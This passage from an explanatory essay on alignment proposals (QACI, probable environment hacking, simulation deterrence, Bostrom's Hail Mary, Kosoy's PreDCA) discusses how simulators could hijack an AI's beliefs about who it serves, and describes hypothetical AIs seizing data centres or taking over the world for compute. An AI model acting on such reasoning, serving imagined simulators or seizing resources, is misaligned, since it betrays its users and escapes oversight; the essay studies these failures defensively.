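| Alice's laptop | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The simulator's replica | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The AI seizes the data centre because the simulator gives more extreme scores than Alice, even though her laptop has more weight and she prefers the textbook. If Alice had given the textbook 0.9 and the data centre 0.1, the totals would have been 0.36 and 0.29, and the AI would have chosen the textbook. To win against a simulator that gives the textbook 0 and the data centre 1, she has to score the textbook higher than the data centre by more than 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or 0.625.

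Leake and Persson suggest that a method called Rose bargaining might replace this simple averaging, because it could make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another. Leake also considers giving each scoring function a fixed number of votes to divide among the actions. That wouldn't change the outcome in the table, since both rows already add up to one. Alice could defend herself by exaggerating her scores to 1 for the textbook and 0 for the data centre, but if there were many possible actions, exaggerating would hide how strongly she prefers one to another.

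### How someone else's answer gets in

Copies of the file can cause errors even without a simulator. If Alice's laptop automatically saves the file to a backup disk, a locating rule could pick the backup. The question would then replace the text in the backup, and Alice would never see it. Leake calls these errors "naive" mislocations and hopes that they average out, because random mistakes shouldn't all favour the same action. For any given way of finding the file, the rule also keeps only the matching moments closest in time, which should often exclude later copies.

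Leake worries more about adversarial mislocations, in which an alien superintelligence or an AI on Earth produces copies that are easy to find. *QACI* suggests locating the first instance of the AI and considering only questions and answers that come before it. This is a sensible way to exclude copies the AI makes after its launch.

It protects much less against a simulator in another universe. A careful replica of Alice's office contains the first observation, the question, the second observation and the AI in the correct order, so the AI in the replica is the first instance in that universe. If the anthropic update favours simulators who imitate important decisions, it could favour this replica too. QACI therefore still depends on Alice's universe having enough weight.

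The random string may not help either. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a device that generates random bits produces every possible string in some branch. Leake asks whether aliens could use this to forge any file that people might create. A hypothesis that locates Alice's real file also has to specify the branch in which her computer produced her particular string, so a longer string might make the real file and a forgery harder to locate by the same amount.

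Signatures have a similar limit. Leake and Persson want a code that people can compute but the AI cannot, perhaps because it requires a quantum computer and the AI has only an ordinary one. That restriction applies only to the AI they build, and an alien civilisation could compute the code with its own quantum computer. An AI that somebody else launches during Alice's week could also fill the future with false answers. The preference for early answers helps only if Alice finishes first, and Leake lists this danger among the unsolved problems.

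Even at the right location, the program that inserts the question could change more than the file. It might also alter a line in Alice's diary. The check that the inserted text reads back correctly would still pass. The preferences for short programs and a shared past make such a change less likely but don't rule it out. In Leake's dialogue, one character admits that the rule leaves the programs "a lot of degrees of freedom", perhaps too many.

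*QACI* has a neater solution when the question comes from quantum randomness, which is to use another branch of history where the random device produced different bits. The two branches are the same until the device runs, so nobody has to edit the universe. This makes the meaning of "if the file had been different" much clearer, provided that the locating rule selects those branches.

If the file is 1,000 bits long, the chance that random bits spell out one particular question is 2^−1000. So when the Alice in such a branch reads a clear request to choose an AI's goal, she can infer that she is almost certainly the hypothetical person in the definition. She might panic, refuse to answer, or decide that people in her situation matter more than people on Earth. This could happen even if there is no simulator and the file is located correctly.

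Leake addresses the problem through characters who discover that they are fictional and decide to keep discussing AI alignment. She argues that some people understand such situations well enough to keep helping the world outside, and one character says she could do so herself. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how someone would react to an experience nobody has had. Alice's colleagues could rehearse by occasionally putting readable questions in her files. A real Alice who saw one would then have an ordinary explanation for it, and her colleagues could see whether she stayed calm.

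### Criticism and unfinished work

Many people object that no computer could work out the answer. *The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the definition only has to point at human values, and that a sufficiently capable AI will learn a good model of those values anyway. The AI can estimate the answer without computing it, as with Christiano's definition, but it also needs a good guess about *which* Alice the definition selects.

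In the discussion of *all we need is a pointer*, which makes the same case, one reader thought it unsafe to assume that an AI would handle open philosophical questions correctly by default. Another participant was 60% confident that almost everyone would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the outcome depends heavily on who receives the file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes leaving the choice of decision theory to the past user. This seems more workable here than in Christiano's version, because the score is a fixed mathematical quantity that the AI's behaviour can't change. Alice could still make a bad choice, or encounter a threat in one of her calculations.

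The AI in Leake's dialogue pursues only its score and, by Leake's own account, would take over the world for more computing power if it could, so its designers have to confine it to a single output. One reader thought that an AI under so many constraints would probably need to be strongly superintelligent to be useful at all. When someone made a similar point about Orthogonal's plan, the reply was that QACI now scores actions instead of worlds, so a weaker AI could produce something modest, such as written advice. Even a modest output depends on a decent estimate of what Alice would have answered.

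Leake and Persson believed their formal statement contained most of the critical details, but the signature function, the physics and the method for combining scores were still provisional. Leake asked others to look for errors. Few did so in public, and one commenter on Orthogonal's launch announcement regretted how little LessWrong's readers had engaged with the agenda. Orthogonal had expected significant progress within months to years. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing QACI in 2026.

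## An AI that serves whoever causes its inputs

QACI's designers fix the question before they launch the AI, so the AI never takes instructions from Alice while it works. An everyday assistant would have to, and its goal might be "find whoever causes the keystrokes you receive, and do what that person really wants". Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of design DWIM, short for "do what I mean". If Alice words a request badly, the AI can work out what she intended.

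But the AI relies on its world model to work out who typed the text. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes how a distant superintelligence could exploit this by changing what the AI believes is its most likely environment. He calls this attack probable environment hacking.

### An attack that sends nothing

Suppose Alice's AI starts thinking about superintelligences in distant galaxies. Some of them may want the matter and energy around Earth, which they can't reach but the AI might one day control. They could get these resources by running many AIs just like Alice's and feeding them keystrokes just like hers. Alice's AI can't tell by introspection whether it is one of these copies. If it expects many copies to exist, it concludes that a superintelligence probably causes its keystrokes, and it starts doing what that superintelligence wants.

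Yudkowsky expects this to happen by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI uses naturalised induction or something similar to work out what causes its inputs. In naturalised induction, a reasoner treats itself as part of the physical world.
2. The AI believes that distant superintelligences probably use a logical decision theory and care about what happens in the region it could eventually affect.
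3. The AI has a goal that somebody can redirect by changing its beliefs about its environment.

The goal "serve whoever causes the keystrokes" meets the third condition. A stop button wired to the AI's inputs works differently. If the AI halts whenever a certain input reads 1, Alice can halt it by pressing the button, even if the AI believes the signal came from another galaxy. The button protects Alice only if she presses it in time. Yudkowsky advises designers to think twice about any design that lacks such a check and in which the AI's beliefs about its environment could cause a catastrophe.

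The second condition explains why a superintelligence would run copies that can't physically affect Earth. An agent that considered only physical effects would have no reason to run them, but one with a logical decision theory treats its decision as also determining what Alice's AI predicts. If it decides to run the copies and Alice's AI predicts this accurately, the AI stops serving Alice.

The harm comes from the AI's own model and not from any signal, so the AI would do the same harm even if the model were wrong and no such superintelligence existed.

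### Counting the copies

The simplest way to estimate the chance of being a copy is to give every indistinguishable AI the same probability. With N copies and one original, this gives

P(original) = 1/(N + 1)

With one copy, the probability of being the original is 50%. With 99 copies it is 1%, and with a million it is about one in a million.

The formula assumes that the copies exist. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which is about people, not AIs, doesn't establish that anyone runs simulations either. He explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that it shows only that at least one of three possibilities is true, and that someone can accept it without believing we live in a simulation.

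If the AI is unsure whether copies of it exist, its estimate of whether it is a copy depends on how it handles that uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody runs a million copies. It could assign 99% to there being no copies and split the remaining 1% among the original and the million copies. It would then be about 99% sure of being the original. But it could instead weight each possible AI by the probability that it exists. The original would get a weight of 1 and the copies a combined weight of 10,000, so the AI would be about 99.99% sure of being a copy. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

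Weighting by description length can also change the result. Suppose a copy takes *d* more bits to specify than the original, because a program has to describe the simulator's world and find the right computer in it. Each copy then has 2^−d times the original's weight, so

P(original) = 1/(1 + N × 2^−d)

| Extra bits needed to specify a copy | P(original) with one copy | P(original) with about a million copies (2^20) |
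|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | About one in a billion |
| 0 | 50% | About one in a million |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 99.9999% |

The row with no extra bits shows equal weighting. Each doubling of the number of copies makes up for one extra bit, so a million copies make up for about 20 bits. If a copy is easier to specify than the original, as in the first row, a single copy may be enough. More copies don't help if they are all in one building and the shortest description names the building and then the copy, because each doubling then adds a bit to every copy's description.

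A simulator can choose how many copies to run, but the weight Alice's AI gives them depends on how people built or trained the AI.

### Why pay for copies?

Running the copies could take far fewer resources than a simulator hopes to gain. Yudkowsky thinks simulating an AI that has not yet made itself much more intelligent would take extremely little computing power. If a batch of copies uses one planet's resources and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning control of a galaxy with a hundred billion planets, the expected gain is 100,000 planets.

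The simulator would do even better if it could make Alice's AI expect the copies without running them. But an AI that predicts the simulator well will expect it to save the money by not running the copies, so the simulator will gain nothing. A simulator can therefore bluff an AI that has only a crude model of it, but it may have to run the copies to influence an AI that predicts it well.

### Threatening a rogue AI

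The idea of using simulations to change an AI's beliefs about its environment began as a defence against hostile AI. In 2007, Rolf Nelson posted a plan to the SL4 mailing list for deterring an AI whose goal is to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places. In his example, in 2040 the AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

In 2007, Nelson proposed publicly promising that if a friendly AI arrived in 2040 instead of a rogue one, he would ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI with the same goals and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished C if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly. The real rogue AI would have read the promise on the internet, and since it couldn't tell whether it was the copy, it might hold back. In a second version, Nelson would ask the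 friendly AI which promise would have worked best, then act as if he had made that one.

One critic on LessWrong argued that the rogue AI would rewrite itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. Another participant calculated when this would pay. Let P_b be the AI's chance of finishing C if it destroys the Earth, P_g its chance if it doesn't, and P_n the probability that it is not in a simulation. If it ignores the threat, it finishes C only if it is the original, so ignoring the threat pays only when

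P_b × P_n > P_g

If P_b is 99% and P_g is 90%, the AI has to be more than 91% sure that it is the original. If it is certain that one copy exists and considers itself equally likely to be the copy or the original, this probability falls to 50%, which should be enough to deter it. But this calculation takes the copies as given. If people would not bother to simulate an AI that ignores threats, the AI has more reason to ignore them.

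The threat works because a calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, might not count simulated ones, so it might have nothing to lose in a simulation.

Nelson also compared his plan with a scenario from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga's Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him in identical surroundings and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga himself wouldn't surrender.

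Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but that the stakes might justify trying it. He listed several ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". For example, it might destroy the world before it considered the simulation hypothesis, or create many simulated copies of itself. Its designers might also have built in the assumption that its world is real.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar idea called anthropic capture, in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Bostrom classes it as a way of controlling what an AI does, alongside methods such as confinement.

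The built-in assumption that would defeat Nelson's plan could protect Alice. If an AI takes the simulation hypothesis seriously enough for friendly simulators to restrain it, hostile simulators may be able to influence it too.

### Is the belief a mistake?

Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky credited with noticing the security problem, said in the comments on Arbital that the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it. He distinguished two versions. In the weak one, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people can limit the damage by correcting them. This is still hard, because every prediction system may make the same error at once, and the errors can last until a person intervenes. But Christiano thought designers would have to prevent a few errors from causing a disaster anyway, for many reasons that are more ordinary.

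In the strong version, the AI is about 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano regarded this as a failure of learning, because a competent learner should notice when a hundred predictions based on being in a simulation have turned out wrong. He thought giving every observer equal weight was itself a critical learning failure.

To see how the correction could work, suppose the simulation hypothesis gives a 50% chance each day that the simulator visibly interferes, while the ordinary hypothesis predicts that nothing unusual will happen. Each uneventful day halves the odds in favour of simulation. The odds start at 99,999 to 1, so after 17 such days the AI thinks it is probably not in a simulation.

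Christiano also pointed out that AIXI wouldn't automatically accept equal weighting. AIXI is a theoretical agent that predicts with the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of its simple predictors don't follow the simulation argument, and these keep some weight. He left open whether AIXI would put the probability of being in a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but he was confident the figure wouldn't have more than twenty nines. He didn't expect existing learning techniques to assign such a high probability either.

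His point about AIXI rules out near-certainty but not a very high probability. Even a 50% probability could be dangerous if the AI can take one irreversible action on Alice's supposed behalf.

Yudkowsky asked whether the AI's belief that it is a copy was an error. If the AI gives in only when it correctly predicts that a superintelligence will run millions of copies, the superintelligence has a reason to run them. Most of the AIs that believe they are copies will then be right. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave a true one in place, so he wanted a defence that works even if the copies are real.

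This is a serious problem for Christiano's answer. A careful simulator can give its copies uneventful days until the moment it chooses, so the AI on Earth may never see a failed prediction. But that AI is still wrong to believe it is in a simulation, even if a million copies correctly believe the same thing. Alice would want it to act as if it were the original, because only the original's actions affect her. Yudkowsky would rather keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, which Christiano considered futile for sophisticated AIs.

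### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes using simulations to get an AI that has taken over the world to leave people alive. In futures where humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, it would spend a small fraction of its resources on simulating civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI that has just taken over and has not yet had time to make itself much more intelligent.

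If the AI in a simulation spares the humans there, its simulators give it ten real planets. To qualify, before it can find out whether it is in a simulation, it has to commit to leaving the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on. In Matolcsi's view, this is not a threat, because most AIs would still be glad that the simulated versions existed.

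An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can weigh the planets it would gain by sparing the humans against those it would lose. If p is the probability that it is in one of these simulations, it gains an average of 10p planets and loses an average of 1 − p. Sparing them is worthwhile if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the simulators will reward it, p has to be more than 1/6.

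If leaving people on Earth slows the AI's expansion, the AI may lose more than one planet. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. Since this is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants could offer the AI more than that in return.

The number of copies matters less to the paperclip AI than to Alice's AI, which uses the probability that it is a copy to decide whose wishes to serve. The paperclip AI already has its goal, and it chooses the action that will produce more paperclips. The alignment researcher Nate Soares argued that an AI that cares about the outside world has no reason to care how many of its copies are in simulations. Giving ten planets to each of a million copies has the same value to it as giving ten million planets to one. Matolcsi agrees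 for ideal reasoners, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully.

One of Soares's other objections was that simulators have no particular reason to reward kindness to humans, and could just as well reward an AI for making giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that humanity's descendants have a better reason than most to simulate this period of Earth's history, and that his post gives the AI evidence of what they would want. *Message to Any Future AI* also addresses AIs directly, and argues that they are probably in a test with an unknown number of simulated levels.

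Soares's most important objection is that too few versions of humanity may survive to offer enough in a trade. If humanity's survival requires 75 independent quantum events, each with a 50% chance, the surviving branches have only 2^−75 of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. Soares calculated that even if the survivors traded away all their matter, they would struggle to get one star for the branches that failed.

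Matolcsi answered that the payment could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours, including versions of humanity whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares replied that a broader group also contains more failures to pay for. This doesn't necessarily defeat the plan. If one civilisation in a thousand survives and each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on these payments, each failed civilisation gets about a billionth of a reachable universe, or around 15 galaxies on Ord's figures. But the plan could fail if similar civilisations nearly always fail together, and nobody knows how strongly their chances of survival are correlated.

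They also disagreed about how well the survivors could imitate a real rogue AI. Soares thought they would have to spread their simulations over an enormous number of possible AIs, so any particular AI should be confident that it was real. Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which details are typical of real worlds either. If half of all civilisations succeed and each success runs two simulations of a takeover, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. A new AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. He argued that learning its creator's name or the strength of gravity shouldn't change this, because such facts are equally surprising whether or not the AI is in a simulation. Soares maintained that a simple physical history should count in favour of being real. They were again disagreeing about weighting, since Matolcsi counts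 AIs with similar experiences while Soares penalises the extra information needed to specify a simulation.

Lucius Bushnaq raised a different problem in the comments on the post, which is that the victorious AI could run its own simulations where it pursues its goals undisturbed. If humanity had one chance in a thousand of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI would need only about 100,000 to make its younger self 99% sure it wasn't in one of humanity's. Matolcsi thought the AI would find it harder to match humanity's rewards than its number of simulations, because some people would give up many planets to save one inhabited Earth.

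People also have to keep the promise after the danger has passed. Wei Dai doubted that anything people do today could bind their descendants, and compared the promise to a child's commitment to spend any future wealth on comic books. Another commenter, Buck, advised people to promise only to think carefully about the idea later, because acausal trade could be dangerous. Matolcsi worried that his future self would feel safe and decide not to keep the promise. This seems a real weakness, because the AI has to predict what the survivors will do, and their reasons for keeping the promise may be much weaker by then.

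### Asking alien AIs for instructions

The best methods of giving an AI good values may be too difficult to use in time, so Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers cruder ones. One is the Hail Mary, named after a long, desperate pass in American football. People who can't specify a good goal deliberately make their AI follow other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. Some of these might have values close enough to human ones to produce a better future than a random goal would.

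In one design, a local AI finds alien AIs in its world model and estimates how each would reply if a message appeared in the alien's visual field, describing the local AI and requesting a program for it to run. The local AI acts on the estimated replies without sending the message. An alien AI might supply a program that serves the civilisation that built the alien AI, or one that serves only the alien AI itself. People would deliberately design the local AI to consider distant agents, whereas Alice's AI would become vulnerable to them by accident.

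Bostrom also proposes a design based on trade, which he presents as new. People give their AI a goal that it can't achieve alone but that other AIs can fulfill using few resources, such as placing a particular one-megabyte file, which he calls a "cookie", in every distant region of the universe. Alien AIs make cookies in exchange for influence over the local AI, and some of them might use that influence to help people on Earth. He calls the goal a porous value because fulfilling it leaves nearly all the space and matter free for other purposes.

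The wish can also serve as insurance if the main goal goes wrong. Let U₁ be the value of the main goal and U₂ the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. For positive U₁, and leaving out a very small term, Bostrom's formula is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose the AI wants paperclips, controls 10^11 galaxies, and has a γ of 0.1. Persuading 1% of alien AIs to make cookies multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI should be willing to give up almost 0.1% of its galaxies, or about 10^8. Bostrom's figure is 10^9, which is ten times what his formula gives. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of this, that 1% of them have human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence over their decisions. With the corrected figure, people would get about 100 galaxies instead of his 1,000. That would still be an enormous gain over extinction, but the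 percentages are illustrations and not estimates.

A simulator could also use copies to manipulate this design. If the AI counts the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien superintelligence can gain influence by copying itself. Competing aliens might waste as many resources on copies as they hoped to win. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, but an alien would then have a reason to prevent other AIs from arising. The designers would need a test for independence that works inside the AI's world model.

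He considers and rejects a cookie that contains the human genome, which was meant to attract only AIs from civilisations like ours. In a small universe, probably no other civilisation would share our DNA, so no alien AI could find the recipe. In a very large one, some would, but so many other civilisations would be using the same trick that almost any genome would be the cookie some AI was looking for. An alien AI could make a cookie with a random genome and expect to gain influence over somebody's AI.

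## PreDCA, which looks for the agents that built the AI

An AI that serves whoever causes its keystrokes can switch to serving someone else whenever its explanation of the keystrokes changes. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a protocol that instead ties the AI to something earlier, its precursors. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently. Alice is one because she could have left the machine switched off. The AI looks for its precursors, works out which are human, infers what they wanted before it existed, and pursues that.

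Alice doesn't have to send the AI instructions or rewards, so the AI has no such channel to tamper with. It also gains nothing by changing her mind, because it takes its goal from Alice as she was before the launch. PreDCA is the most developed attempt to identify an AI's principal by causal connection, though much of it is still an outline.

### Finding the programs that a universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops the theory that PreDCA relies on. They wanted to eliminate the "bridge rule" that connects the physical world to an AI's inputs. Simulators can exploit this rule, and Kosoy and Appel expect it to take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. An AI that needs a bridge rule can also form strange beliefs about its own importance. For example, if somebody throws a towel over its camera, every pixel turns black, which is a very simple event from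 the AI's point of view. A hypothesis that the laws of physics change at that moment therefore needs few extra bits.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world and the output of every program, without using a bridge rule. The AI can be uncertain about both. It checks whether a hypothetical world runs a program by checking whether that world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose a computer in Alice's office tests whether a large number is prime and prints the answer. If the test had come out the other way, the ink on the paper would be different, so this world runs the test. The AI finds itself in the same way, by looking for the inputs on which the world runs the AI's code.

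"Infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to representing uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can leave some matters completely open. With a single distribution, the test would find that almost every program is running.

In a 2022 critique of PreDCA, Martín Soto objected that the test can detect programs that aren't running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, and another searches for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A world that runs only the first would therefore still look different if the second had a different output, so the test would find both. Soto then imagined a program that simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and reports whether the person screams. A plain search for the contradiction gives the same information,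 so the AI might conclude that a world with only the plain search contains a person.

Kosoy answered that it wouldn't. A real or simulated person produces many other outputs during the experiment, and a world with only the plain search contains none of them. Soto accepted this. But if the AI needs evidence of many outputs before it recognises a person, a simulator might be able to fake Alice's typing without creating anyone the AI would recognise as Alice.

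### Who could have prevented the AI?

For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI goes through these steps:

1. Find all the AI's precursors.
2. If any of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an AI that somebody built earlier, discard the hypothesis, because it is probably a malign simulation hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, decide which precursors are human.
4. Infer their utility functions.
5. Act on an aggregate of those functions.

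The AI also has to combine the results from different hypotheses. Kosoy suggested putting all the utility functions on a common scale, or letting each hypothesis vote on what the AI should do, with a weight proportional to its prior probability.

The formal definition of a precursor uses policies, which are rules that give an agent's action in every situation. Let G be the AI and H another agent in the hypothetical world. H is a precursor of G if there is some policy such that, had H followed it, the world would not run G's code.

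This definition covers far more than the AI's designers. Alice's cat is a precursor if it could have gnawed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. However, the definition excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does, so the AI can't create a more easily satisfied agent to serve instead.

The definition fails when a hypothesis leaves no uncertainty about whether an agent launched the AI. If the hypothesis implies that Alice certainly launched it, then supposing she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the usual mathematics gives no sensible answer. Alice would then be missing from the list of precursors. Kosoy's repair is to also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis, such as one that leaves open what Alice did on the morning of the launch, provided they aren't much more complicated to describe. The repair also has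 to work for simulators, because a simulator who was certain to run the AI under a hypothesis could escape detection in the same way.

### Inferring what an agent wants

To infer a precursor's utility function, the AI compares the precursor's policy with policies chosen at random. For an agent H and a utility function U, the score is

g(H | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy serves U at least as well as H's own policy)

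If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as H, the score is 10. A high score means that H's behaviour serves U unusually well. Since anybody's behaviour serves *some* utility function well, the AI also penalises complicated functions. Let K(U) be the description length of U. The probability that H has the utility function U is then proportional to

2^−K(U) ÷ P(a random policy serves U at least as well as H's own policy)

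which equals 2 to the power of g(H | U) − K(U). The same difference measures how much H resembles an agent at all.

Suppose "get a safe AI built" takes 40 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2^100 achieves it as well as Alice does. The difference is 100 − 40 = 60. "Press a lot of keys" takes only 10 bits to describe, but one policy in 2^30 achieves it as well as Alice does, so the difference is 30 − 10 = 20. The first goal is therefore 2^40 (about a trillion) times as probable as the second.

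The result depends on how the AI picks its random policies. Consider a heater whose 200-bit program decides 10,000 times whether to switch on or off. If a coin flip decides each action of a random policy, the chance of matching the heater exactly is 2^−10,000, which gives the heater a score of 10,000. The utility function "act exactly like this heater" takes about 200 bits, so the difference is 9,800, and the heater looks like a very capable agent whose only goal is to act as it does. The solution is to give simple policies more weight. A random policy then matches the heater with a probability of about 2^−200, so the heater's score can't be much above 200 and the difference falls to about zero.

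The complexity penalty could also favour a shallow version of what Alice values. One commenter compared happiness as certain chemical states in the brain with happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well. If the chemical version is 20 bits shorter, the AI will consider it about a million times as probable, and might decide to keep everyone's brain happy in a vat. This objection is weaker if the AI also considers what Alice would do in situations she has never met, because she would refuse to put people in vats. How much weaker depends on the weight PreDCA gives to these situations.

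### Alice's office under two hypotheses

Under the ordinary hypothesis, the world runs the AI's code on a machine in Alice's office. It also runs the programs that correspond to Alice, her colleagues and the cat. Alice could have left the machine off, a colleague could have deleted the code, and the cat could have chewed the cable, so all of them are precursors. None of them gives the AI a reason to discard the hypothesis. The AI excludes the cat, infers what Alice and her colleagues wanted, and finds that they would prefer a textbook on AI safety to the AI seizing a data centre.

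Under the simulation hypothesis, a superintelligence in another universe runs a replica of the office. The replicas of Alice and her cat are still precursors, but so is the superintelligence, because it could have used its computer for something else. Because the superintelligence is not a human, an animal or an earlier AI from the replica's history, the AI discards the whole hypothesis without trying to infer what the superintelligence wants.

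This would meet Yudkowsky's request for a defence that works even if the AI is right about the copies. An AI inside a real replica would also discard the hypothesis and try to serve the Alice of the ordinary world, so the simulator would gain nothing by running more copies.

The second step uses a classifier to sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant ones. The irrelevant group is for animals and other non-human agents in the AI's ordinary past. Kosoy suggested the classifier could use an agent's score and computing resources, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science.

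The classifier would have to be extremely accurate if simulation hypotheses start with most of the weight. If they lead by a million to one and the classifier removes 99.9% of their weight, they still lead by a thousand to one. To reduce them to a hundredth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, the classifier could miss no more than one part in 100 million. Removing bridge rules should reduce the initial lead, but nobody knows by how much.

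The classifier can also fail by discarding the true hypothesis. Aliens who might have invaded Earth are precursors under ordinary physics, and the classifier must not label them as simulators. Conversely, if the replica's owner is a descendant of humanity, a classifier using a rough model of humans might classify her as one of the people the AI should serve. Soto doubted that a model of human thinking would help much, since a hypothetical attacker can resemble a human as closely as the AI's search for hypotheses allows.

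### A simulator closer than the user

Kosoy proposed another method that relies less on recognising humans. The AI looks among the precursors for the user, meaning the agent with the tightest causal loop to it. Alice sees each character on the screen almost at once, and the AI soon sees her reaction through its camera. A colleague in another building may take hours to respond, and a civilisation around another star would take years.

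To measure the loop, the AI considers what would happen if it acted at random, and calculates how much another agent's observations would reveal about its own actions. If it printed one of 256 equally likely symbols and Alice read it correctly, her observation would carry eight bits of information about its action. Someone who could see only whether the screen was on would learn at most one bit. The AI also does the same in the other direction, calculating how much its own observations would reveal about the agent's actions. This is harder because no camera records every signal in Alice's nerves.

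Soto argued that a simulator could be more tightly coupled to the AI than Alice is. The simulator could slow the simulation down and read the AI's output before the replica of Alice sees it. It could also make microscopic changes to what the AI perceives that depend on the simulator's own behaviour from moment to moment. If the AI picks the agent most tightly coupled to it, it will pick the simulator.

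Kosoy replied that the AI would treat every agent whose loop is shorter than a set threshold as a user, rather than picking the most extreme agent, and would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one. It would therefore discard a hypothesis in which both Alice and a simulator fall under the threshold. Soto then asked whether the simulator could also slow Alice's loop enough to put her over the threshold. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to match everything the AI can see, or the evidence will refute it. The simulation must therefore compute the AI responding to Alice and Alice responding to the AI, so it can't make their loop much slower.

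Soto pointed out that the AI won't know every detail of its surroundings, so it might not notice small delays. But a small delay leaves Alice inside the threshold. Kosoy was more worried about a simulation whose Alice is good enough to fool the AI but too crude for it to recognise as an agent.

| Agents inside the threshold | What the AI does with the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Alice | Keeps it and serves Alice |
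| Alice and the simulator | Discards it |
| Nobody | Discards it |
| The simulator, with a crude Alice whom the AI doesn't recognise | Keeps it and serves the simulator |

Kosoy's replies answer Soto's original point, since a tighter loop doesn't help the simulator while Alice is still present. The last row is still a problem because the AI sees only keystrokes and camera images, and many things much simpler than Alice's brain might produce them for a while. Kosoy suggested that the AI could accept crude agents as possible users, or that anything able to imitate Alice well enough might be an agent with similar values. She thought that settling this would take more mathematics.

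A simulator can also do harm without becoming the user. It can leave a perfect replica of Alice in place and give her whatever she wants if the AI hands over the data centre. The AI would correctly identify her and her values, but act on a false belief about how to serve them. The threshold wouldn't prevent this. Searching for malign precursors might, but Kosoy said in her exchange with Soto that she no longer thought a model of human cognition and similar filters were necessary.

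Soto also doubted that any human-designed procedure could remove every attack from such a vast space of hypotheses. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every attack that their assumptions allow, however many there are. Soto agreed that variety alone doesn't make defence impossible. The comparison shows what a successful theory would look like, but PreDCA has an informal argument rather than the precise definitions and proofs used in cryptography.

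### Would Alice reach the same conclusion?

Kosoy dropped the filters because she conjectured that agents using bridge rules would disagree about simulations, as the Oracle and the farmer do in Matolcsi's story. She expects this disagreement because each agent gives its own viewpoint a special status.

She restated the protocol in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and named the idea the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. It holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose simulators replicate Alice's office to deceive her AI. The AI watches Alice closely, so they have to simulate her too. A physicalist Alice identifies herself with a computation rather than a particular body, so she should expect to find herself in the replica as well. She and the AI would then assign the simulation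 about the same probability.

If the conjecture is true, an attacker can take over the AI only with a hypothesis that Alice would also believe and in which she is still the user. The AI might be wrong about the world, but it would be acting on beliefs she shares. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an aligned AI as one that maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. An AI with more evidence than Alice can still do better than she could, because it starts from her beliefs and updates them.

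Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy isn't sure that a human counts as a physicalist agent. In 2022 she also thought the conjecture might require the two agents to have similar utility functions. Using it here would then be circular, since the AI is supposed to get Alice's utility function by this method. Crude simulations are again a problem, because the real Alice has no reason to expect to be in a replica that contains only a puppet of her. Kosoy replies that the puppet has to be good enough to fool the AI, and that the AI could count low-fidelity users if necessary. But a detector that accepts puppets is also more likely to find a second user in the real office, and the AI would then reject the true hypothesis.

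### Errors that Alice couldn't correct

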